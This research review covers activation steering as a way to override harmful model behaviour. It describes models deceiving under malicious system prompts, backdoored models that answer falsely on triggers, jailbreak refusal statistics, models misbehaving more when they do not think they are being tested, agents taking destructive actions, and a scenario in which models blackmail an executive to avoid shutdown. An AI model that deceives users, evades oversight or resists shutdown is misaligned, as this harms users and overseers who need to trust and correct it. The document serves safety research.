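A more practical test is whether steering can restore good behaviour in a model told to behave badly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, using malicious system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In the honesty test, the prompt described a mistake the model had supposedly made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions. A user then asked about the mistake. In the compassion test, the prompt made the model dismissive towards people in distress.

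Herbster and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates honest from dishonest responses, and the threshold that best divides them. They compared three methods:

- *Fixed addition* adds the same vector at every token.
- *Target projection* changes only tokens on the dishonest side of the threshold, and moves each of them to a set position on the honest side.
- *Mirror projection* also changes only those tokens, but moves each by an amount proportional to its distance from the threshold.

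The last two methods push hard where they act. In the honesty test, the target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response, and mirror projection moved each token past the threshold by seven times the distance it had fallen short.

The table gives the results for Llama. A separate model scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. The last column gives the accuracy lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on this exam.

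| Condition | Honesty | Compassion | Coherence (honesty / compassion) | MMLU points lost (honesty / compassion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 81 | 95 / 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 | 25 | 94 / 88 | – |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 78 | 89 / 87 | 13 / 7 |
| Target projection | 77 | 75 | 87 / 91 | 16 / 4 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 71 | 89 / 95 | 3 / 0 |

All three methods recovered more than half of the lost honesty and most of the lost compassion. In Qwen, honesty rose from 31 to between 54 and 80, and compassion from 20 to between 71 and 78. Mirror projection lowered Llama's exam score the least but also restored the least honesty. Target projection lowered the exam score so much in the honesty test because ordinary exam questions fell near or below Llama's honesty threshold, so the method steered them too.

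The effects lasted through conversations of five to ten turns, but fixed addition made the model repeat itself more and more. None of the methods measurably slowed the model.

These results came from steering both the prompt and the response. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty rose from 24 to no more than 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. If so, much of the recovery came from making the model less confident in dishonest answers, which left less confidence for steering to override during the response.

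### How confident the bad behaviour was

The honesty scores do not show how settled the dishonesty was. An average of 24 could mean that every response was evasive and scored about 24, or that a fifth of the responses were frank and scored 95 while the rest scored about 6. Sampling each scenario many times without steering would show whether the model ever told the truth in it, but Herbster and colleagues do not report this test.

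They also tested Llama on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Llama answered honestly 53.6% of the time without steering and 81.2% with target projection, a shift of 1.3 when converted to log-odds. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice made it misbehave on unrelated questions and lowered its honesty on MASK to 46.2%. Target projection raised that to 79.4%, a shift of 1.5. The honesty direction came from the original model but still worked on the fine-tuned one.

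The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to general questions 40.7% of the time. Honesty steering reduced this to 24.2% with target projection and 20.8% with mirror projection, shifts of 0.8 and 1.0 in log-odds. All these behaviours started close to even odds, where a modest shift in log-odds changes the probability substantially. A shift of 1.5 would raise the probability of an honest answer from 1% to only about 4%. Averaging over questions understates the shift on each one, so steering may have been stronger than this, but the experiments do not show that it could reverse a near-certain answer.

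AuditBench comes closer to testing settled behaviour, because its developers trained models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then tries to identify the behaviour. In the two groups of models that Herbster and colleagues tested, the investigator succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering and 83% to 91% when it could steer the model towards honesty. An earlier honesty vector had given no improvement, so the result depended heavily on the choice of vector.

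An auditor may need only a few confessions, however. If a model confessed in 2% of its answers, an auditor who asked 20 questions would have a 33% chance of getting at least one confession. If steering raised the rate to 10%, that chance would be 88%, even though the model would still deny the behaviour in nine answers out of ten. That chance is a good measure of how useful steering is to an auditor, but it can double without steering reversing the model's usual answer.

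### Steering frontier models

Anthropic has steered several of its Claude models to find out whether they behave well only because they recognise they are being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the company did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers built vectors from internal features related to evaluations and from contrasting sentences that labelled a scenario as fictional or real. Steering against these vectors made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and sometimes made misaligned responses more common. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on LessWrong, reports that the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 8%.

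The size of that shift depends on the true rate behind the measured 0%. If it was 1%, the log-odds moved by 2.2, and if it was 0.1%, they moved by 4.5. Either would be a substantial push, but the model still behaved well 92% of the time. The vector also acted on how the model represented its situation, not directly on the misbehaviour. If a model would misbehave in 8% of the scenarios it treated as real, then removing every sign of a test would raise the rate to 8%, and steering further in the same direction would not raise it any more.

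Steering had a smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests. The steering made the model write about being tested less often, but had less effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. Behaviour may therefore have changed little because some of that awareness remained. Anthropic also suggests that noticing something artificial about a request may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same steering would make it less cautious with real users.

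Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the same kind of experiment, in which suppressing these representations increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models. Anthropic writes that awareness of being evaluated has so far had only modest effects on the behaviour of the later Claude Sonnet 5, although the model mentions it much more often than its predecessors did.

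Steering also changed how readily Mythos Preview took destructive actions while working as an agent. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4b*, vectors for calm and positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while vectors for frustration, paranoia or a careful, perfectionist character had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, positive emotion was likewise elevated just before destructive actions. Here too, steering seems to have affected the model's actions by changing how much it deliberated beforehand.

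At least one developer has also listed steering among its safeguards for a public model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said in the system card that the model would be less effective at tasks such as designing the training of highly capable AI, and named steering vectors as one possible method. Anthropic has since modified this restriction, which it had applied without notifying users. Making answers less useful is easier than reversing a settled choice, because many small departures from the model's best answer can achieve it.

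## What goes wrong when the push is made stronger

Log-odds change linearly with steering strength only over a limited range, so overriding a very confident behaviour may require a push stronger than that range covers. *Why Steering Works* measures what happens beyond the range and offers a formula for it.

### Where the straight line bends

The experiments use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing a target trait and the other its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability. It is a proxy for the model's ability to reply sensibly, because garbled or off-topic text takes probability away from both answers.

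As the steering strength m increases from zero, preference rises linearly at first, then levels off. Utility is highest near zero and falls as m moves away from zero in either direction. Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct both showed this pattern. Scaling up changes to the model's weights also produced it, so it is not specific to steering vectors.

The proposed explanation is that activations from ordinary text occupy a limited region, and later layers have learned to process only that region. A factor between 0 and 1 describes how well they cope with a steered activation:

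D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−k)

Here m₀ is the strength that brings the activation closest to the normal region, L sets how far the push can go before D drops, and k sets how steeply it drops. The preference is then

(a·m + β) × D(m) + b

where a is the shift in log-odds per unit of strength, β is the preference contained in the unsteered activation, and b is a fixed offset. Utility follows a similar formula without the term a·m, so it can only decay.

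Whether the decay protects a confident behaviour depends on how the initial preference is split between β and b. If it is all in β, the decay weakens the preference as much as the push, and the model reaches even odds at m = −β/a whatever D is. If it is all in b, the decay weakens only the push. The table shows both cases for an answer that starts at 1%, using invented values (a = 2, L = 16, k = 1 and m₀ = 0).

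| Steering strength | No decay | Decay, preference in β | Decay, preference in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 35% | 38% | 20% |
| 4 | 97% | 85% | 35% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 91% | 20% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 83% | 6% |

In the last column, the answer never becomes more likely than its alternative, and pushing harder than 4 makes it less likely again. This is the collapse that *Why Steering Works* describes, and it happens only when k is above ½. At exactly ½, the preference levels off instead, as the measured curves do.

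Normalisation alone can produce such a curve. Suppose the program adds a vector v to the hidden state h at the last layer, and v is at right angles to h. Normalisation divides the sum by its length, which is |h| × √(1 + m²|v|²/|h|²). The log-odds between two tokens then follow the formula exactly, with k = ½, L = |h|²/|v|² and m₀ = b = 0. With a = 2 and L = 16, an answer that starts at 1% would reach even odds at a strength of 2.3 and level off near 99.97%. The bend would not prevent an override in this case, but the calculation compares only two tokens. As the original logits shrink, tokens whose logits v raises even more can overtake both, so that the model writes neither.

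The formula fits the measurements closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. However, a preference curve has up to nine adjustable constants, because positive and negative strengths each get their own values of m₀, L and k. A curve that flexible will fit almost any smooth bend. The check on test questions refitted the constants instead of predicting the new results, and R² fell to 0.70 in one case. The bend is well established, but the fits are weak evidence for the explanation.

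Preference is also a poor guide to what the model writes once utility has fallen. Suppose steering makes the wanted answer nine times as likely as its opposite but cuts their combined probability from 99% to 1%. The model then gives the wanted answer 0.9% of the time.

A better vector can achieve more than a stronger push. On questions about psychopathy, Gemma and Qwen both gave the persona's answer 50% of the time without steering. A difference-of-means vector raised this to 53% and 55%, respectively. A vector trained to widen the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable raised it to 99% and 98%. Neither model had a preference to override at the start, so the test doesn't show how much confidence the better vector can overcome.

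### Prompts that move the wrong way

All this assumes that the push points the right way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about personality, dangerous behaviours and political or ethical attitudes. For each question, they measured how much the vector changed the difference between the two answers' logits.

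The average change was positive, but between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on which of seven kinds of prompt the vector was built from. The share varied more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. High confidence cannot explain the shifts in the wrong direction, because it can make a shift in the logits too small to see in the probabilities but cannot reverse its sign.

While the response is linear, raising the strength does not help the questions that steering shifts in the wrong direction. Suppose the shifts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 31% are negative. Doubling the strength doubles every shift, so the same 31% of questions move twice as far in the wrong direction.

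Braun and colleagues traced the differences in how well steering worked across behaviours to the examples used to build each vector. Each vector is the average of the activation differences between pairs of examples. Where these differences pointed in similar directions, steering was strong and reliable. For the least steerable behaviours, they were scattered, so the average represented few of the pairs well, and examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the vector. Much of the unreliability therefore seems to come from the vector rather than from how confident the model was initially, although Braun and colleagues did not group the questions by initial confidence.

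Steering hardly affects other prompts. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) adjusted the strength to how closely each vector matched the prompt's topic, which usually gave values of about 3 to 4. About a quarter of prompts still showed no meaningful change in the logit difference. A strength of 8 almost always produced a meaningful change, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

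The threshold for an effective change was a shift of only 0.2 logits in the intended direction, which raises an answer from 50% to 55%, or from 1% to 1.2%. A shift in the logit difference at a strength of 8 therefore does not show that the answer changed. If the model was also very confident on some of the resistant prompts, reversing its answers there would have taken several logits more, at a strength where the text was already breaking down.

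### Text that drifts from the task

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this breakdown for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included punctuation habits, pirate talk, deception and impressions of Marie Curie. They raised the steering coefficient from 1 to 20, and another model scored each response for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

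Trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range and approached zero at the highest strengths. The trait score probably falls because a judge can find little deception, or any other trait, in incoherent text. Measuring the model's preferences among prewritten answers would miss this, because the model doesn't write anything. Entropy also rises when strong additions overwrite tokens the model was confident about, which is another sign of the same breakdown.

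Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 out of 100 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received a written instruction instead. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages probably include strengths that no developer would choose, so they overstate how much careful steering reduces quality. The usable range of strengths also depended on the data. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

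Misalignment behaviours such as deception and manipulation peaked at lower trait scores than personas or style habits, and their scores began to fall at lower steering strengths. In a separate comparison, steering produced these behaviours about as well as an instruction did, averaging 71.3 against 69.4. Steering was much worse than an instruction at producing impressions of public figures, averaging 51.4 against 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a tendency the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie convincingly.

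Strong steering can also change traits that nobody meant to steer. Becker and colleagues tried each vector on ten sets of questions about topics such as accepting correction, cooperating with other AI systems and awareness of being an AI. For nine of the ten sets, the vector that most often moved answers in the intended direction came from a different set. This is about what one would expect if it made no difference which set a vector came from. A push towards one safety property may therefore strengthen or weaken others, and these side effects are likely to grow with the strength of the push. Developers who raise the strength to overcome a confident behaviour would need to retest the model's other safety properties at the new strength.

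### Pushes that help the answer already ahead

The result of a push can also depend on which answers the model is already likely to give. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups all the texts a model might write by the answer they reach. Each group is a basin, and the total probability of its texts is the basin's mass. The model has high outcome-level confidence in an answer when that answer's basin has nearly all the mass.

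They hypothesise that directions researchers label "correct" or "safe" largely track this mass. To test this, they trained classifiers to pick the more probable answer from pairs of wrong answers, so the training data contained no correct answers. On a science exam, the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a method that chose the answer with the most probable wording. The model usually gives correct answers the most mass, so a direction that tracks mass can be mistaken for one that tracks truth.

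If the hypothesis is right, steering along such a direction should help whichever answer is already ahead. Yu and colleagues built a vector in Gemma-3-4B-PT by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. They applied the same vector to questions where the correct answer started with more probability and to questions where the wrong one did. In both groups, the answer that started ahead gained more than the other. This happened on questions about social bias and about safety.

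Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10% and the wrong one 90%. Shifting the log-odds by 0.5 towards the correct answer would raise its probability to 15.5%. If the same vector instead favours the leading answer by 0.5, the correct answer's probability falls to 6.3%. Steering would then fail on the questions where it is most needed, and making it stronger would lower the correct answer's probability further.

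The vectors in this test came only from questions on which the model already favoured the correct answer. The difference between correct and wrong answers was therefore also the difference between probable and improbable ones. When Yu and colleagues built vectors from questions on which the model favoured the wrong answer, these pointed in nearly the opposite direction in a two-dimensional projection. Vectors built from confident errors might work better for overriding such errors.

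The steering test also used only one small model and strengths from 0 to 0.10, so it is weak evidence about strong pushes. The hypothesis cannot hold for every vector, because other experiments have reversed answers the model preferred. In one, a steered model gave Paris as the capital of England. But where the hypothesis does hold, steering could fail because the vector pushes towards the answer the model already prefers, and this would look like resistance from a confident model.

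### Layers that absorb small pushes

A model might also correct a push before it reaches the output. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested for this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their basins are regions of activation space, unrelated to Yu and colleagues' groups of texts. They took an activation from ordinary text, rotated it by a small angle without changing its length, passed it through several layers, and measured how far the output moved.

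Small turns away from a natural activation changed the output little, so the layers were squeezing nearby points together. The output changed fastest when the activation had turned by about 90 degrees in a random direction. There was usually a ridge between two natural activations, where a small turn changed the output a lot, but usually none between artificial activations with similar statistics. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that natural activations sit in separate basins, that later layers pull small disturbances back, and that steering works by moving an activation over a ridge into another basin.

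The geometry helps explain why random pushes do so little. Adding a vector that is at right angles to the activation and equally long turns the activation by 45 degrees. Adding one ten times as long turns it by 84 degrees, which is still short of the ridge at 90. The ridge for a useful steering direction is much closer.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found neighbouring basins for refusing and complying. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. The model presumably complied with such requests almost every time, so one well-aimed change seems to have overridden a settled behaviour. However, its developers also trained it to refuse, which may make the refusal basin unusually easy to reach.

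The strength can also be chosen separately for each activation, so that the steered activation lands inside the target basin. When steering from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than a fixed strength did. A fixed strength is evidently too weak for some activations and too strong for others.

A ridge is compatible with the straight line in log-odds if the line describes an average over many prompts. On a single prompt, a ridge implies that a push has little effect until it crosses the ridge and a large effect after that. If the ridge lies at a different distance for each prompt, the average effect rises smoothly even though the effect on each prompt jumps. The straight-line fits used such averages, so they could not have shown the jumps.

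If behaviour on single prompts does jump as the push gets stronger, tests that use a weak push can mislead. A push that changes nothing at half strength might still succeed at full strength, and extrapolating from the weak result would wrongly suggest that the behaviour was too settled to move. Finlayson and colleagues did not measure whether the ridge is higher or further away when the model is more confident, as it would have to be if confidence caused the resistance.

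### Returning to the topic after a push

Models can also correct themselves in the text they write. McKenzie and colleagues observed models restarting their answers after being steered towards irrelevant subjects. In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while steering boosted an internal feature for body positions at every token. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, said that it had made a mistake, and began again. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 for relevance and the second scored 75, although it still brought in a law from optics.

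The model restarted this way in only 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and never in 7,892 trials without steering. About half of the restarts improved on the first attempt, which gives the recovery rate of 3.8%. With the 26 self-correction features disabled, the model restarted in 5.5% of steered trials.

In a separate test of ten steering strengths, restarts were most common slightly below the strength at which first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. With stronger steering, the text became repetitive and the model recovered less often.

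To find out what prompts the model to correct itself, McKenzie and colleagues gave it the same off-topic openings with steering switched off. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. With steering on, it tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about 50% of those. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a correction, without the model detecting the interference in its activations. Continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

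Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. Across 447 cases, steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text of the same length as the correction therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's wording or from internal processes that counter the push.

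On balance, these trials are evidence that steering can override a settled behaviour. Without steering, the models' average scores were 88 to 92, so they were almost certain to stay on topic. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B's first attempts averaged 26, and over 96% of trials ended without a successful recovery. A large drop was expected, because McKenzie and colleagues set the strength to produce low first scores, but they did find a strength that achieved this and left the text readable.

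Recovery from an irrelevant topic is also weak evidence of how a model set on a harmful answer would respond to steering. Text about body positions is plainly wrong in an explanation of probability, and the model can detect that when it rereads its output. If steering makes a deceptive model answer honestly, the answer fits the user's question and need not look like a mistake, though it could if the model had instructions to deceive. McKenzie and colleagues did not steer towards honesty or any other safety-related behaviour, or test additions to the logits. Such additions would probably cause restarts too, because the stray text alone can trigger one.

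Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of trials with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. An operator could use such an instruction to protect a model against tampering, but an attacker could also use one to weaken steering that a developer added for safety.

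## Whether harmful behaviour is produced with high or low confidence

Whether steering can prevent harmful behaviour and still leave the text readable depends on how confident the model is when it produces that behaviour. Most available measurements cover confidence in individual tokens. Few experiments have resampled harmful behaviour to measure how often it recurs.

### Refusals and harmful answers

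In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested four instruction-tuned models with 1,000 jailbreak attempts, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They averaged the entropy across all tokens in each response. In all four models, this average was higher for harmful answers than for refusals.

| Model | Entropy of refusals | Entropy of harmful answers | Chance that a random harmful answer has higher entropy than a random refusal |
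|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 72% |

The last column converts the reported effect sizes, assuming that the entropies in each group are normally distributed with equal spread. If a harmful response and a refusal were paired at random, the refusal would have the higher entropy in a quarter to a third of pairs. Harmful responses have clearly higher entropy on average, but entropy is a poor guide to whether a single response is harmful.

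Shen and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates the model's probability on a few refusal templates, whereas a successful jailbreak leads to text that the model has had little training in producing. When they sorted tokens by function, words that acknowledge a risk had the lowest entropy and words that show willingness to help had the highest. This matters more for steering than the averages do, because words that show willingness often determine whether the rest of the answer is harmful.

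Part of the gap is probably unrelated to harm, because refusals are formulaic, while a full answer to almost any question allows more choice of wording. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals by a Qwen2.5 model opened with "I'm sorry, but I". To separate the two explanations, one would need to compare harmful answers with harmless ones of similar length.

Shen and colleagues also used entropy as a training signal. The model wrote several responses to each of 15,000 unlabelled prompts, and training favoured those with lower entropy. The share of jailbreak attempts that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Favouring high entropy lowered it to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. Because training compared responses to the same prompt, refusals must have tended to have lower entropy than other responses to that prompt, not just lower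 entropy than answers to other prompts. But as training continued, the model began to refuse some harmless questions. This fits the explanation that the wording of refusals gives them low entropy in response to almost any prompt.

Whether a model refuses also seems to be largely settled before it writes the first word. In seven models, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used the activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal, and scored 0.992 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance.

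Sampling at a high temperature tests how well behaviour survives when token-level confidence falls. A temperature of 2 halves every logit gap, so if only two tokens are possible, a token with a probability of 1% rises to 9%. At that temperature, features linked to refusal were active less often in the first few tokens than at a temperature of 1. But on prompts that a model had answered harmlessly, rather than refused, under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the responses sampled at a temperature of 2 were harmful. The harmlessness of these answers was evidently much more settled than their wording, although many of the prompts may have offered little opportunity for harm.

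### After harmful fine-tuning

A model trained to misbehave may be more confident in its harmful answers than an aligned model under attack. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on code with security flaws. This further training makes the model misbehave on unrelated subjects too.

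In the main comparison, each model processed the same 400 answers from each of nine datasets and generated no text of its own. Giordani measured the entropy at every token and the total log-probability of each answer. The table gives the average entropy for five of the datasets.

| Answers | Base | Instruction-tuned | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
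| To factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Insecure code | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Help with harmful requests (Toxic) | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Veiled insults (Implicit Toxic) | 2.11 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

Training on insecure code made the model less confident than the instruction-tuned version on all nine datasets, both harmless and harmful. Its entropy moved 25% to 44% of the way back to the base model's. Giordani concludes that such training erodes the earlier alignment and lets the base model's tendencies return.

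In one example, the token after "I wish I could" might begin a harmful answer. The instruction-tuned model put most of its probability on continuations such as "help" and "provide". The other two versions spread theirs more widely, and their likely continuations included "control" and "erase". If fine-tuned models generally spread their probability this widely at such points, moderate additions to the logits could redirect them, as they did in the base models that Hu and colleagues steered.

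However, entropy along a fixed text does not measure confidence in that text. On the insecure code, the instruction-tuned model had the lowest entropy of the three versions but gave the code by far the lowest probability, because it was confident that other tokens would come next. Its average log-probability for an answer was −105, compared with −18 for the model trained on insecure code, which was much more confident in the flawed code, as expected after training on such examples. Measuring how confident the model trained on insecure code is in its own harmful answers would require letting it write them.

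The instruction-tuned model's entropy was about the same on harmful answers (1.14) as on answers to ordinary instructions (1.11) and factual questions (1.14). This suggests that the entropy gap between refusals and harmful answers in *Safety Instincts* arises mainly because refusals are predictable, not because harmful content is unusually uncertain. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from a different model and from answers that model did not write.

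Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tracked confidence in refusals during harmful fine-tuning. To find "safety tokens", they first used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate safe responses to harmful questions. They then compared next-token probabilities along these responses between that model and its base model, and kept the 50 tokens with the largest average increase from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma.

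They then trained the instruction-tuned model on school mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. Its average confidence in the safety tokens on harmful prompts fell with each round of training, as did the share of safe responses.

Like the results for the persona questions, these are averages over prompts, so they do not show whether the model became undecided on every prompt or nearly certain to comply with some.

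Wang and colleagues also tested adding to the logits directly, but on the base model rather than the one they had trained to misbehave. Adding 5 to the logits of all 50 safety tokens at every step cut the overall success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, a fall of 4.6 in log-odds. Adding the same amount to random tokens left the rate at 35.0%. Some of the fall may come from damaged text, because boosting safety tokens such as "I" and the comma at every step could make a response useless to an attacker without making it a refusal.

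Almost completely suppressing the safety tokens raised the success rate only to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that safe behaviour depends on a small set of tokens. But the number of prompts that failed fell by only about an eighth, so these tokens were far from essential to this base model's safe responses.

Their method for preserving safety gives better evidence that confidence in these tokens matters. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes to the safety tokens' original probabilities but leaves the other tokens largely free to change. When up to 10% of the training examples were harmful, between 5.8% and 9.3% of harmful requests succeeded on one benchmark, and between 13.5% and 29.5% on another. Keeping the refusal words probable therefore preserved much of the model's refusal behaviour.

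### Deceptive answers

*Confidently Deceptive* compared three models' confidence when they answered honestly and when they deliberately gave false answers. For the false answers, the models were instructed to state an incorrect answer plainly, make it seem honest, or express the greatest possible certainty in it. The table covers 100 two-option ethical dilemmas, on which the models almost never deceived unless instructed to. Entropy is averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning, while the last two columns cover only the final answer.

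| Model | Entropy, no falsehood requested | Entropy, falsehood requested | Probability of answer tokens, no falsehood requested | Probability of answer tokens, falsehood requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.11 | 0.98–1.05 | 0.97 | 0.77–0.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.76 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.82 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94–0.95 |

Instructions to lie made Qwen more confident in its tokens on average but less confident in its final answers. The other two models became less confident in their tokens on average, while their confidence in their final answers hardly changed. Average entropy was therefore a misleading measure of Qwen's confidence in the lie itself, suggesting higher confidence when it had fallen. The final-answer probabilities come only from responses in which the program could locate the answer, which were 58% to 82% of GLM's responses.

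When a model lies on request, its confidence in the lie may partly reflect how reliably it follows instructions. Two other benchmarks pressure models to deceive without instructing them to. On these benchmarks, token probabilities separated deceptive responses from others only moderately, with scores of 0.52 to 0.74 for Qwen and GLM, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the models how likely their answers were to be true worked better, with scores of 0.72 to 0.88. A model can thus write an answer with nearly normal token-level confidence while rating it as probably false.

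*Confidently Deceptive* also includes a version of Qwen3-32B trained to choose the unethical option in nearly 22,000 dilemmas. Its entropy was lower than the original model's in every matched comparison. For example, entropy fell from 1.22 to 1.08 on one of the deception benchmarks when the prompt didn't ask for a falsehood. Entropy fell whether or not the prompt asked for deception, and the responses also became shorter, so the drop seems to reflect a general change in how the model writes.

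This is the opposite of what Giordani found after training on insecure code. The two experiments used different training data, and one measured entropy on the model's own text while the other measured it on fixed texts. Together they give no reason to expect harmful fine-tuning to consistently raise or lower entropy.

Models with backdoors were usually somewhat less confident in false answers than in correct ones. *Confidently Deceptive* tested models trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name or a morning timestamp. In five of the six combinations of model and trigger where the backdoor worked, the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote was 0.86 to 0.91 for correct answers and 0.78 to 0.83 for false ones. In the sixth, a Qwen2.5-72B model triggered by a woman's name, it was 0.89 for correct answers and 0.90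 for false ones. Training a model to give false answers evidently does not produce the near-certainty that *ConfGuard* found in models trained to repeat a fixed string.

### Resampling a plan to blackmail

Unlike these measurements, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how often a model would reach the same harmful outcome, in this case blackmail, if it started again from some point in its reasoning. In the paper's scenario, a model works as an email assistant at a company. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down and replace it. The prompt gives the model a private space for reasoning and tells it to consider what the situation means for its goals.

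The study used 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. At every sentence, the model that had produced the text wrote the remainder 100 times, and another model classified the results.

Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to resample before the idea stayed out of the text, a measure they call resilience. They then compared outcomes when the idea was present with outcomes when it was absent from the entire remainder of the text. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions.

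Statements about self-preservation, such as saying that survival is the main goal, disappeared after one to four rounds of removal. Removing them barely changed the outcome (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003 nats). For an outcome that is otherwise 50/50, 0.003 nats is a change of about four percentage points. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email the executive a threat, were harder to remove and had larger effects once they were gone. When Macar and colleagues removed each sentence only once, all types looked about equally important, because the models could write the missing plan again.

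A steering method that suppresses a plan at one sentence could fail for the same reason. If the plan returns after 80% of removals, steering that always works on the current sentence would still usually fail to stop the plan. Steering would have to continue through the later sentences, even if the model had low confidence at each one.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, expressing doubt, ethical concerns or an alternative approach. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in a different context had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The experimenters also sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some targets they cut the rate of blackmail by up to 100%.

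The difference was much smaller just after the insertion. The model visibly changed its plan after 67% of the sentences it had written itself at that point and after 62% to 65% of the others. The effects on the final outcome differed much more, so the models probably often returned to blackmail after the less natural insertions. Macar and colleagues say that models often ignore or quickly overwrite such insertions.

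The result is relevant to how strongly to steer. A moderate addition to the logits mostly selects among sentences the model might have written anyway, so it resembles the sampled insertions. An addition large enough to force very unlikely text is more like a handwritten insertion, and the model may return to its plan afterwards. This is only an analogy, because the experiment changed sentences, not logits. The sampled insertions may also have done better partly because a suitable sentence is easier to find where the model is already inclined to doubt its plan.

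Macar and colleagues selected only texts that ended in blackmail, so their experiment does not show how likely a model is to choose blackmail when it starts from the prompt. This makes it hard to say how confident the model was in choosing blackmail. A reduction of 100% would mean much more if the model had been resorting to blackmail in 95% of continuations than in 20%.

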